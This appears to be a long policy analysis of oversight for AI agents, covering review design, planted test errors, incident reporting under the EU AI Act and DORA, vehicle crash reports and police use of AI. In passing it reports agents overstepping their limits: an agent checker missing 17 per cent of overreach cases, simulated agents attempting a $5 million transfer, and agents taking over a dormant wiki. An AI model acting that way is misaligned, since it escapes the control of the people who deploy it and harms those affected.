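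Swedish breast screening provides unusually good evidence on when to use a second reviewer. Two radiologists normally read every scan. In MASAI, a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women, software rated the risk of each scan and sent only the riskiest to two radiologists and the rest to one. The radiologists' reading workload was 44 per cent lower than with standard double reading, and they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women rather than 5.0. Fewer cancers were diagnosed between screening rounds (1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76), which suggests that single reading did not cause more missed cancers. The radiologists also saw the software's marks on the scans, so the improvement did not come only from better use of second readers.

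A second AI model costs less than a second radiologist but is less likely to be independent of the model it checks. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two language models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Anthropic now offers a model that checks Claude Code's actions in place of the user. In the company's own tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. The checker may still be better than a user who approves nearly everything, but 52 cases are too few for a precise comparison.

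A waiting period works differently, because it gives people time to change their minds. Luca and colleagues (2017) estimated that American states' waiting periods for buying guns reduced gun homicides by about 17 per cent. But an AI model that looks at the same file tomorrow will probably reach the same answer, so delaying an agent's action helps only if someone uses the time. The customer may see the notice and cancel, as India's 24-hour rule allows, or a fraud report may arrive about the recipient. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer if they reasonably suspect fraud, which gives them time to contact the customer.

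### Designing the review

Fewer, longer reviews can remedy the 1.2-second signatures at Cigna only if the organisation chooses the right cases. Suppose a team has 600 minutes a day. It can review 600 payments for one minute each and catch 15 per cent of the errors in them, or review 100 payments for six minutes each and catch 60 per cent. If 2 per cent of payments are wrong and the team picks at random, the quick reviews catch 1.8 errors a day and the slow ones 1.2. If the team instead picks 100 payments of which 6 per cent are wrong, the slow reviews catch 3.6. An organisation that raises its threshold for review therefore needs a good way to find the risky cases, such as payments to new recipients, or must concentrate on those where an error would cost most.

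An organisation can plant test errors to find out whether its reviewers are paying attention, which it cannot learn from override rates or response times. Airports have long done this by projecting images of weapons onto the X-rays of real luggage. A bank could add invented refusals, each containing a known mistake, to an officer's queue and make sure the software never carries them out. If she catches 24 out of 40, her catch rate is probably between 45 and 75 per cent. Even a rough estimate like this is far better than none, and it is the kind of evidence Green wanted before anyone relies on human oversight. The planted cases also make errors less rare, which should help her spot real ones. However, they need to resemble the agent's actual mistakes, or she will learn to recognise the tests.

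The bank should use the results to improve the review before it uses them to judge the officer. If everyone misses the same planted error, the screen probably hides the relevant fact. If the officer loses her bonus for missing errors but not for stopping good payments, she will begin stopping too many of them.

Random checks below the threshold can also show whether the threshold is in the right place, if the officer decides each case before she sees what the agent did. If she disagrees with the agent about as often below the threshold as above it, and the losses are similar, the threshold is not separating risky actions from safe ones and the bank should redraw it.

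## Incident reporting: which failures must be reported, and how fast

Some errors will get past even a well-designed review, and the bank will learn of them when customers complain. The bank can correct these errors itself, but an incident report also lets others learn from them, including banks that run the same model and have not yet noticed the fault.

The threshold for a report can be lower than the threshold for a review, because a bank has to review every action above the review threshold but report only the failures. Reviewing 1,000 payments at $6 each costs $6,000. If 20 of them are wrong and a short report takes $30 of staff time, reporting all 20 costs $600. A $40 mistake is rarely worth a review in advance, but if 50 banks use the same model, one report about it may prevent thousands of similar mistakes.

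A regulator that received a report of every 40-dollar mistake would probably overlook the important ones. The usual solution is for firms to log small failures internally and report only serious ones to an authority, so the definition of "serious" determines which failures the authority hears about.

### What the AI Act counts as serious

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

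- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission's official online text of *Article 73*, as amended in July 2026, sets a limit of 15 days for reporting an incident, counted from when the provider (or, where applicable, the organisation using the system) becomes aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach that harms people's collective interests in several member states. The first report may be incomplete.

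These limits suit a single accident but are long for a repeating fault. If a recruitment system that wrongly excludes women screens 1,000 applications a day, it can process 15,000 before the 15-day deadline. Article 73 requires the provider to report immediately once it has established a likely causal link, and discrimination in several countries might count as a widespread infringement, which has a shorter deadline. But a provider that is slow to investigate can still take most of the 15 days to report.

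The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) applies the definition to indirect harm, such as a loan refused because a credit score wrongly marked the applicant as unreliable. But it also says that only breaches that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale" should be reportable. A bank therefore probably doesn't have to report wrongly refusing one applicant, but it does have to report if its scores exclude a whole neighbourhood.

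The Commission reasons that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. That is a fair concern, but the Act uses the word "serious" for the other three kinds of harm and does not say that a breach of rights must be serious or large. A court could therefore read the provision more broadly than the draft does.

The draft is more specific about property. Damage is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the loss should in any case exceed 5 per cent of the purchase price. This test works for a machine or a house, but it is hard to apply when an agent sends someone's savings to a stranger, because money in a bank account has no purchase price.

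An employer or bank that uses another company's system must tell the provider and the authorities about a serious incident immediately, which means within 24 hours according to the draft. If it can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's duties. The provider must investigate the incident, and must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause. Developers usually want to correct the agent's instructions and restart it right away, but they should save the logs and the model version first.

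### When the duty starts

Under the amended *Article 113*, most of the Act, including Article 73, has applied since 2 August 2026. Article 73's reporting duty probably binds nobody yet, because it covers only high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules that define that class to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. The law firm Pinsent Masons counted incident reporting among the high-risk duties when it reported the agreement to delay them, but no official text seems to settle whether the reporting duty is delayed too.

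The Omnibus also exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. An employer could buy a recruitment system in November 2027 and use it for years without its provider ever having to report a failure. The exemption for systems intended for public authorities ends in August 2030.

### Four thousand misdirected rents

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to report major technology incidents since January 2025. The rules also cover operational failures in payment services, so they can apply when a bank's AI agent makes a mistake, even when nobody has attacked it.

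The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines a major incident. The incident must affect a critical service, which includes any financial service that needs authorisation. It must also either involve malicious access that may lead to data losses or meet at least two of six thresholds.

Suppose a bank's agent misreads a file after an update and sends 4,000 customers' rent payments, 900 euros each, to their former landlords. Staff fix the fault after 20 hours. The payment service has 300,000 customers and handles an average of 200,000 payments a day, worth 60 million euros in total.

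| Criterion | Main thresholds | The misdirected rents | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | Over 10% of the service's clients, or over 100,000 clients; or over 10% of a normal day's transactions, by number or value | 1.3% of clients; 2% of payments; 6% of value | No |
| Reputation | Media coverage, or repeated complaints from different clients | Hundreds of complaints | Yes |
| Duration | Over 24 hours, or over 2 hours of downtime in a critical service | 20 hours, with no downtime | No |
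| Geographical spread | An impact in two or more member states | One member state | No |
| Data losses | Lost, altered or exposed data that harms the business or its compliance | The agent misread the data but did not change it | No |
| Economic impact | Costs and losses over €100,000 | €3.6 million in refunds | Yes |

The bank meets two thresholds, so it must report. It must send a first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A fuller report follows within 72 hours and a final one about a month later. The first two deadlines are much shorter than the AI Act's 15 days, which makes sense because a failure at one bank can spread to others within hours.

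The bank must count its costs toward the economic threshold without subtracting any money it recovers. If it refunds the tenants, 112 misdirected rents are enough to exceed 100,000 euros, even if every former landlord returns the money the next day. The complaints would then meet the second threshold.

Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 2,000 loans over three months. The bank loses some interest, perhaps less than 100,000 euros. Few applicants complain, because they assume the refusal was correct. The fault lasts far longer than 24 hours and may affect more than 10 per cent of applicants, so the bank could meet two thresholds. But the duty covers events that compromise the security of the bank's systems or disrupt its payment services, and a lending agent that works as designed but judges people badly arguably does neither. The economic criterion would not help the applicants either, because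 it counts only the bank's losses.

The rules are stricter about intruders. If someone breaks into the bank's critical systems in a way that could expose data, the incident is major even if nobody loses money. One hacked account can therefore require a report when a hundred honest mistakes do not. The stricter rule is reasonable because the bank may know little at first about what the intruder did.

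The regulation also covers failures that are individually small. If incidents with the same apparent cause occur at least twice within six months and together meet the test, the bank must treat them as one major incident. It must check for these monthly, although the smallest firms are exempt. For example, if the agent misdirects 60 rents in March and another 60 in May, each batch costs 54,000 euros and the two together cost 108,000. The rule works like adding up payments to prevent splitting, and it would suit AI agents well because a fault in a model tends to recur until someone fixes it.

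### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Mandatory reporting on automated systems has a longer history in American road safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies since 2021 to report crashes involving fully automated vehicles or advanced driver assistance. For fully automated vehicles, companies at first had to report even minor crashes that caused any damage. In June 2025 NHTSA exempted crashes that likely caused $1,000 or less in property damage and had no more serious consequence. It also gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes.

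There seems to be no published estimate of how many reports the 1,000-dollar threshold removed. Comparing the number of reports before and after June 2025 would not show it, because robotaxi companies were expanding quickly. Adjusting for mileage would not isolate the effect either, because safer driving could also lower the number of reports per mile. The effect may be modest, since repairing even a scraped sensor can cost more than 1,000 dollars.

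Minor crashes can be informative. In May 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 vehicles after low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Nobody was hurt, but the collisions showed that the software handled such barriers badly, and the next collision might have been with a chain across a cycle path. A reporting threshold based on repair costs would miss some of these crashes. NHTSA could track them by asking for a monthly count of crashes that cause less than $1,000 in damage, sorted by what the vehicle hit.

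The number of reports also depends on how well a company can detect its own failures. In the first ten months of crash data, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of them involving Teslas. NHTSA warned against using the figures to rank manufacturers. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, while some other manufacturers hear about a crash only if a customer complains. Likewise, a bank that logs everything its agent does will report more failures than one that doesn't. If a regulator treats the higher number as a sign of worse performance, it will discourage firms from keeping logs.

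### Near misses

In a near miss, something goes wrong but luck or a safeguard prevents the harm. One example is the simulated agents that tried to transfer 5 million dollars and failed only because the account held too little. Near misses are useful because they are so common. If a payment limit stops 199 of every 200 wrong transfers, the bank has 200 errors to learn from for each one that costs a customer money.

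Article 73 does not cover near misses, because a serious incident must lead to actual harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, makes the same distinction. It calls an event that does harm an "AI incident" and one that could have done harm an "AI hazard", and the European Commission cites these definitions in its draft. European financial firms can voluntarily report a significant cyber threat before it causes damage, but this option does not cover an agent's own mistake, which is not a cyber threat.

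American medical device law goes further and requires manufacturers to report a malfunction that injured nobody if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The same test would suit high-stakes agents. A bank would report the 5-million-dollar attempt because the next account might hold enough money for it to succeed, but it would not report an agent that nearly booked the wrong meeting room.

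Article 55 of the AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed such a report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Hennis (2026), in a training company's blog post titled *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the episode does not obviously meet the Act's definition of a serious incident, since nobody died, no infrastructure failed and no serious property damage is known.

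He suggests that the EU's Code of Practice for these models, which OpenAI signed, may help explain why it reported anyway. Signatories recognise in the code that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Under the code, developers are also supposed to consider near misses when they reassess their safety measures, but they do not have to report each one. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said when the company filed its report, so outsiders can't judge whether it did so without undue delay.

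### Harms that only a comparison reveals

Some harm involves no single event to report. Suppose 5,000 people from one district apply for loans, and an unbiased score would approve 3,000 of them, but a biased one approves 2,750. The bank has wrongly refused 250 people and correctly refused 2,000. An official who examined any single file would probably find nothing odd. The bias shows up only if someone compares districts.

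The Commission's large-scale test would cover this case if the bank or its provider noticed the pattern. But the deadline runs from the day someone becomes aware of the incident, so a firm that never compares refusal rates across districts never has to report. The rules therefore also need to require firms to check for such patterns. A lender could compare refusal rates every month, just as financial firms must already check for recurring incidents, and report any gap above a set size that it cannot explain.

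*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the draft guidance assumes one system and one occurrence, and so overlooks harm that arises when several systems interact. In one of its examples, pricing algorithms at German petrol stations reacted to each other, and prices rose without any agreement to raise them. No single algorithm malfunctioned, so it is unclear which provider would have had to file a report or what the report would have covered.

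They are right about the gap, though the draft is slightly broader than they suggest. It includes indirect causes, "unexpected system behaviour" and significant drops in accuracy, so a provider could report its own part in a chain of events. But the draft provides no way to combine the parts. If three companies' agents each contribute a little to the same loss, each company may reasonably conclude that its own part was not serious. An authority can connect them only if all three file reports and describe the event in similar terms.

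The OECD's common reporting format, published in February 2025, was designed to allow such comparisons. It has 29 questions on topics such as the harm, the people affected and the system. Only seven are mandatory, which is sensible because a firm may know little in the first days. However, the format is voluntary and gives no one a reason to file a report. The OECD's own monitor of AI incidents relies on news stories, which seldom cover events as unremarkable as 250 loan refusals.

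### Why firms stay silent

People often fail to report harm even when they have a duty to. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies of side effects from medicines and found that a median of 94 per cent went unreported. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals' internal reporting systems recorded only 14 per cent of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff often had not realised that an event was reportable. A vague definition of an AI incident would have the same effect, and it is harder to tell a bad decision from a malfunction than to notice that a patient has fallen.

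Other firms stay silent because a report can cost them money. Suppose a lender discovers a fault that would lead to 200,000 euros in claims if it became known, and there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will find out if the lender says nothing. On purely financial grounds, the lender will stay silent unless the total cost of being caught exceeds 4 million euros. A regulator can encourage reporting by raising the penalty for concealment, making discovery more likely or reducing the cost of an honest report.

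In October 2023, a car operated by the robotaxi company Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The omission was discovered, and the company later paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million and a criminal fine of $500,000. Cruise had video of the crash, and its regulators soon had it too. A loan applicant whom an AI agent wrongly refuses has no comparable evidence, so a lender that leaves out such a failure is much less likely to be caught.

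In August 2025, a committee appointed by the Reserve Bank of India recommended a dedicated system for financial firms to report AI incidents. To encourage honest reports, supervisors would take a tolerant approach to firms that disclose problems promptly and in good faith. They would be lenient about a first or isolated error if the firm had proper safeguards and corrected the cause. American aviation has taken a similar approach for decades. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty if she has not committed another violation in the previous five years.

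Tolerance for first errors is hard to apply to AI because it is unclear what counts as a first error. If 50 banks use the same model and each makes the same mistake once, it is a first error for each bank, but the model has made it 50 times. Supervisors should tolerate first errors only until they have warned the other banks about the fault. The tolerance should also apply only to penalties, not to repayment, because a customer who has lost her rent money needs it back even if her bank has never made the mistake before.

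### Sectors with no duty to report

Many existing reporting duties depend on the kind of damage and apply whether or not AI caused it. The table shows the main ones for the eight sectors, assuming that the EU's high-risk rules start on their new dates.

| Sector | European Union | United States (federal) |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Major technology and payment incidents | Serious computer-security incidents at banks, within 36 hours |
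| Credit | Large-scale breaches of rights | No duty for wrongful refusals |
| Employment | Serious incidents under Article 73 | No general duty |
| Housing | None, unless a tenant score counts as a credit score | No general duty |
| Education | Serious incidents under Article 73 | No general duty |
| Healthcare | Device failures; breaches of rights under Article 73 | Device failures |
| Insurance | Major technology incidents; breaches of rights in life and health pricing | No general duty |
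| Law enforcement | Serious incidents under Article 73, for listed uses | No general duty |

In the United States, no general federal rule requires any of the eight sectors to report an AI failure as such. AI failures in policing there have often come to light only through the press or the courts. In Europe, Article 73 will require reports of many such failures, but financial firms and makers of medical devices will generally have to report only breaches of rights under it, because other rules cover their other failures. Article 73 will usually not cover wrongly refused insurance claims, because Annex III does not list claims decisions.

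Housing has the least protection. When Mary Louis was refused a flat because of her SafeRent score, neither the company nor the landlord had to tell an authority. The alleged discrimination reached an authority only because she and others sued.

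## Law enforcement: the argument for treating every agent action as high-stakes

Lawsuits have also revealed many AI errors in American policing. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, after face recognition software matched an old driving licence photo of him to a grainy security video of a man stealing watches. Police held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

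A face search doesn't move money or refuse anyone anything, so neither an amount trigger nor a refusal-only trigger would have caught the error. An effect trigger would have caught the error only if the trigger applied to the search as well as the arrest that followed. A blanket rule avoids this problem by treating every action by a police force's AI agents as high-stakes.

### The argument

The case for a blanket rule has five premises:

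1. A police error can cost someone her liberty or her life.
2. Nobody can easily reverse such a loss or put a price on it.
3. The stakes of an output are not fixed when an agent produces it, because a routine summary may later guide an arrest.
4. The person affected cannot opt out and often does not know that AI was involved.
5. The force that would label an action low-stakes has an interest in that label.

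If all five are true, a force cannot reliably separate its agents' serious actions from their trivial ones, so it should treat them all as serious.

Sam Relins and Daniel Birks of the University of Leeds make the point about changing stakes and draw the blanket conclusion in section 5.3 of *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a July 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They state the conclusion tentatively, as something it is "not unreasonable to argue".

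Relins and Birks write about general-purpose AI, meaning systems built on language models that will attempt almost any task, rather than about agents in particular. But their point about changing stakes is stronger for agents. If software only writes a summary, an officer may check it before acting on it, whereas an agent may use its own summary to search a database and send a patrol car.

### What an error costs

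Williams's case shows how hard it is to price a wrongful arrest. Detroit settled his lawsuit for $300,000 in 2024. Federal law caps compensation for wrongly convicted federal prisoners at $50,000 a year in most cases, or about $171 for 30 hours. The two figures serve different purposes, but the range between them is too wide to help a police force set an amount trigger.

Even so, most of what a police force does, such as ordering printer paper, booking training rooms and approving holidays, could not deprive anyone of their liberty. An agent's mistakes in these tasks would cause the same nuisance as in any other office, and having a human review each task would waste time.

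Relins and Birks partly answer this by arguing that if every officer uses AI to draft, summarise and sort, the combined effect on what the force knows and how it decides may be profound, even if each use seems minor. That may well be true, but nobody would find a combined effect by reviewing one action at a time. The force would have to compare a large sample of outputs, for instance to see whether summaries describe people from one ethnic group as "aggressive" and people from another as "distressed" for the same behaviour.

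People can also die because police fail to act. For example, software that assesses the danger to victims of domestic violence might wrongly rate a woman's risk as low, leaving her without protection. Because police errors can be so severe, slow responses are a concern as well as hasty ones.

### When a routine output becomes evidence

In October 2025, officials in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa, on the advice of West Midlands Police. The force's intelligence report cited a match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. In January 2026 the chief constable admitted that the error came from Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant. The police evidence had other faults, so the ban might have gone ahead even without this error.

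Asking Copilot the question probably looked like background research at the time. The answer became high-stakes only when the force used it to justify a ban. A trigger based on effects would have missed this if applied when the question was asked, as people who favor treating every agent action as high-stakes would expect.

But a police force could also let agents write summaries without review, and require anyone who relies on one for an arrest, a search or a public order decision to read the original sources first. The force would then spend no time reviewing summaries that nobody relies on.

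This works only if people can tell where a claim came from. The chief constable evidently could not tell, because he had earlier told members of Parliament that AI was not to blame. A police force would need to mark AI-generated text and keep the mark when someone copies the text into another document.

A check at the point of use also misses harm caused by nobody using the output. Relins and Birks give the example of software that sorts incoming reports and keeps putting one kind of crime, which mostly affects one group of people, at the bottom. No officer relies on those reports, just as the retailer's manager never opened the applications below the sixtieth. In both cases, someone has to read a random sample from the bottom of the pile.

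### Who knows, and who chooses the label

Williams learned about the face search only because a detective remarked during his interview that the computer must have got it wrong. A suspect who doesn't know about the search cannot challenge the match, and the police lose a complaint that might have revealed the error.

Public records provide little of the missing information. Britain has a national standard under which public bodies describe the algorithms they use, but it does not bind police forces. Only two records about police algorithms had appeared by 2025, according to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026).

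A police force saves staff time when it labels an agent's work low-stakes, but the people wrongly stopped or arrested bear most of the harm. They may also struggle to recover damages. *Law-Following AI*, an article on the legal duties of AI agents, notes that immunity rules often protect officials and the state from liability. A police force therefore has less reason to label its agent's work honestly than a bank that must refund fraudulent payments does.

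It can also be unclear who in a force applies the label. The National Policing Institute's *American Policing Is Adopting AI Faster Than It Can Govern It* (2026) describes a meeting of leaders from more than a dozen American police agencies. Of these, 83 per cent had formally deployed an AI tool and 61 per cent had put a person or committee in charge of AI. The institute found that these arrangements did not settle who approves a particular use or what happens when an output is wrong. The group was small and Microsoft hosted the meeting, so the percentages are weak evidence about American policing as a whole.

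A police force's interest in how its agent's actions are labelled is a good reason to let someone else, such as a regulator, choose the labels, but a weaker reason to label every action high-stakes. A single label wouldn't end the arguments either, because people would then dispute what counts as law enforcement. This problem already arises in the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems. Software that helps customs officers find goods that break import rules falls outside the law enforcement category, but may fall inside it if customs also use it to detect crimes.

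Jorgensen and colleagues offer some evidence on whether people can agree about stakes. They had 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and 4 academics work in small groups to rate 13 police uses of AI as low, medium or unacceptable risk. All four groups that rated predicting reoffending found it unacceptable, and all three that rated live face recognition chose medium. Ratings for transcribing and translating calls and interviews ran from low to unacceptable, and no use got a low rating from every group.

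The workshop groups found it easier to agree on which uses were dangerous than on which were safe. That supports a basic safeguard for every use, with stricter ones for the uses that most people fear. But the workshop was small, and most participants already worked on racial bias in policing, so other groups might judge the uses differently.

### Other fields with the same features

Child protection workers can take a child from her parents, immigration officers can detain people, and benefit agencies can stop a family's income. In each case the person affected cannot opt out, may not know that software was involved, and depends on the agency to decide whether the action counts as high-stakes. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and its repayment demands drove many of them into serious debt.

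If the five premises justify a blanket rule for the police, they nearly justify one for all of these agencies. Relins and Birks would probably accept that, since they expect the same failures in other public services. It seems fairer to read the argument as being about the state's power to coerce people, whichever agency uses it, than to fault it for applying too widely, as a critic could. The police still stand out for speed, because an officer can use force within minutes, whereas most benefit decisions leave some time to appeal.

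### Attention and delay

A blanket rule can spread reviewers' attention too thin. Suppose a force's agents take 20,000 actions a day, and its staff have 100 hours to review them. Reviewing every action would allow 18 seconds for each, while reviewing only the 200 that could lead directly to a stop, search or arrest would allow half an hour for each. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that oversight can cost so much that it removes an agent's main advantage, that it works by itself.

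Delay matters most in emergencies, but a quick review can still be a good one. On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The school district uses software from Omnilert to search images from 7,000 cameras for guns, and the software flagged his crisp packet as a possible weapon.

According to a timeline published by Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a member of the county police department's staff had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Allen told The Banner, a Baltimore news site, that police pointed guns at him, handcuffed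 him and searched him.

The reviewers made the right decision within two minutes, but it did not protect Allen because the software also sends its alerts straight to principals, as The Banner reported. The district could hold each alert until the reviewers confirm it, but staff would lose up to two minutes' warning of a real gun. It might be better to send the alert at once and have the police dispatcher check the reviewers' decision before armed officers approach anyone.

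The state's inspector general for education rejected the family's claim that the software was racially biased, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The software can also miss guns. ArcaMax reports that an Omnilert system failed to detect the weapon in a January 2025 school shooting in Nashville.

When even two minutes is too long to wait, police can act first and seek approval afterwards. Under the EU's AI Act, police need permission from a court or an independent authority to use live face recognition in public. In an urgent case they may start without it, provided they ask within 24 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop and delete the results. Delay is therefore a reason not to require approval in advance, but not a reason to avoid logging an action or reviewing it the next day.

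### Why Relins and Birks doubt human review

Relins and Birks do not expect human review to make general-purpose AI safe. They accept it for narrow tools such as a face matcher, which gives a score that an officer can weigh against what else she knows. But general-purpose AI does the officer's analysis for her. To find a mistake in its summary of a case file, she must either already know the right analysis, in which case she did not need the summary, or work it out herself, in which case the summary saved her no time. Relins and Birks therefore call human review "conceptually incoherent" for many of these tasks.

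Their paper thus supports the blanket classification, but they doubt its usual remedy. They want forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have developed tests for specific police tasks and gathered enough evidence from them. They also want forces to prefer narrow tools where these would be sufficient, and they want an independent body to have power over police use of general-purpose AI.

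Relins and Birks are right about omissions, but their charge of incoherence goes too far, because checking a claim can be much quicker than writing it. If each of ten claims in a summary links to a page of a 60-page file, an officer can check them all in a few minutes. But she will not discover that the summary left out an alibi on page 41 unless she reads the whole file.

A pause would also be hard to enforce. Officers already use AI on personal devices and accounts, with or without approval, according to the National Policing Institute. If a force banned its own logged system, some of the work might move to chatbots the force cannot monitor. But a tool is much harder to withdraw once staff depend on it, which is a good reason to test first.

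*Law-Following AI* proposes a different remedy for agents that exercise government power: developers should design them to refuse illegal orders, and anyone who wants to deploy one in government might first have to show that it follows the law. This would help against an official who tells an agent to spy on his critics, but less against honest mistakes. Detroit police had a warrant for Williams's arrest, and an agent that scrupulously followed the law could have applied for the same warrant based on the same bad match.

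### One classification, graded duties

Defenders of a blanket rule can meet many of these objections by attaching different duties to the one classification. Every action would count as high-stakes, but the force would:

- log every action, and record who later uses the output;
- review a large sample of outputs that describe or rank people, cases or reports;
- require a person's approval before any coercive step, such as a stop, search or arrest.

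Logging a shift rota takes no officer's time, and the 200 serious actions still get a proper review. A critic can object that this still depends on a threshold, since somebody must decide which steps are coercive. The objection holds for approval, because an action's effect triggers the duty to approve it.

Even so, the blanket part has a purpose. If an agent does something that nobody thought to classify, the force has a record of it. When an arrest turns out to be wrong, an investigator can trace it to the summary that misled the officer. The blanket part also puts the burden on the force to justify a lighter duty, so nobody else has to prove that a heavier one was necessary.

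### The main laws are selective

The EU's AI Act does not treat all police software alike. Point 6 of its Annex III lists five high-risk uses in law enforcement:

- assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime;
- lie detection;
- evaluating the reliability of evidence;
- assessing someone's risk of offending, where the assessment does not rest solely on profiling or personality traits;
- profiling people during the detection, investigation or prosecution of crimes.

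The Act bans predictions of crime that rest solely on profiling or personality traits. It lists face recognition separately, under biometrics.

The European Commission's draft guidelines justify the attention to policing by citing the imbalance of power between police and the public, and the risk of surveillance and arrest. These reasons resemble the first premises of the blanket argument, but the draft leaves much police software outside point 6, including patrol schedules, website chatbots, number-plate readers, gunshot and weapon detectors, and crime maps that do not profile individuals. It also leaves out tools that only translate, transcribe or search evidence, because they do not judge whether the evidence is reliable.

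The draft excludes plate readers because they identify vehicles, not people, but it concedes that police might later use the data to reconstruct someone's journeys. A provider that classifies a system before selling it will often miss such changes in use. The draft's rule on linked agents would catch some of them. For example, if an agent combined plate readings with personal records to pick out suspects, the combination would be high-risk.

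The Act's strictest review duty, in Article 14(5), is that two people check each remote biometric match. But EU or national law can lift this duty as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, the fields where a false match can do the most harm. A second person also adds little without separate evidence. In Williams's case, a security contractor who had seen the thief only in the video picked him out of a set of photos.

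The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), sets rules for federal agencies. AI is "high-impact", even with human oversight, if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on matters such as civil liberties or safety. An agency using high-impact AI must test the system, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and, where appropriate, offer people a human review and an appeal.

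The memorandum lists police uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including face recognition, crime forecasts, social media monitoring, weapon detection and the tracking of vehicles over time. The list covers several tools that the EU draft leaves out. However, an agency can rebut the presumption itself by having an official write down the reasons. The agency's chief AI officer gives these to the Office of Management and Budget on request, and the agency generally publishes a summary. The agency therefore decides whether the label applies to its own tools, even though it benefits from avoiding the label, and publication only partly restrains it.

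The "principal basis" test can also miss AI outputs that contribute to an arrest. An officer may combine a summary, a plate alert and a tip, none of which is the principal basis for the arrest. The memorandum does not bind state and local police, who make most American arrests, so it would not have covered Detroit or Baltimore County.

British data law restricts automated police decisions according to their effects. Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018, as amended in 2025, covers decisions that seriously harm someone's interests and are made without meaningful human involvement. A police force must normally offer the same safeguards as a company. It may withhold them for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as practicable. The rule doesn't cover an agent's summary that misleads an officer, because the officer makes the decision.

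The same Act does impose something close to a blanket duty. Police must keep logs whenever anyone collects, changes, consults, discloses, combines or erases personal data in an automated system, however minor the task. Until the 2025 amendments, they also had to record why someone had consulted or disclosed the data. Without that reason, an investigator will find it harder to see when a routine record became the basis for an arrest.

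### Six police outputs

The table applies the EU draft, the American memorandum and the graded version of the blanket rule to six outputs. The entries for the memorandum assume that a federal agency uses the software.

| Output | EU draft guidelines | US federal memorandum | Duties under a graded rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated leaflet | Not a listed use | Presumed high-impact only if legally binding or if it directly informs a decision | Log; a speaker of the language checks anything about rights or duties |
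| Shift rota | Outside point 6 | Possibly, if it moves staff to new tasks or teams | Log |
| Incident summary | Probably outside point 6 | Only if a principal basis for a serious decision | Log and sample; read the original before acting against anyone |
| Number-plate alert | Outside point 6 | Presumed high-impact if it tracks vehicles over time | Log; confirm the plate and vehicle before a stop |
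| Face match | High-risk, under biometrics | Presumed high-impact | Log; find separate evidence and get approval before an arrest |
| Drafted police report | Probably outside point 6 | Only if a principal basis for a serious decision | Log; the officer checks and signs; keep the first draft |

The argument for treating every agent action as high-stakes is hardest to make for the rota. A bad rota could leave a district without patrols on a dangerous night, but a commander sees it beforehand and can change it. The memorandum might cover the rota to protect the officers, since it also protects federal employees from some decisions about their work.

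The harm a mistranslated leaflet can do depends on its content. If the software mistranslates advice on bicycle locks, someone may buy the wrong lock. If it gets the date of a bail appointment wrong, someone may miss the appointment and be arrested. This supports basing the checks for each translation on its content rather than applying the same duties to all of them.

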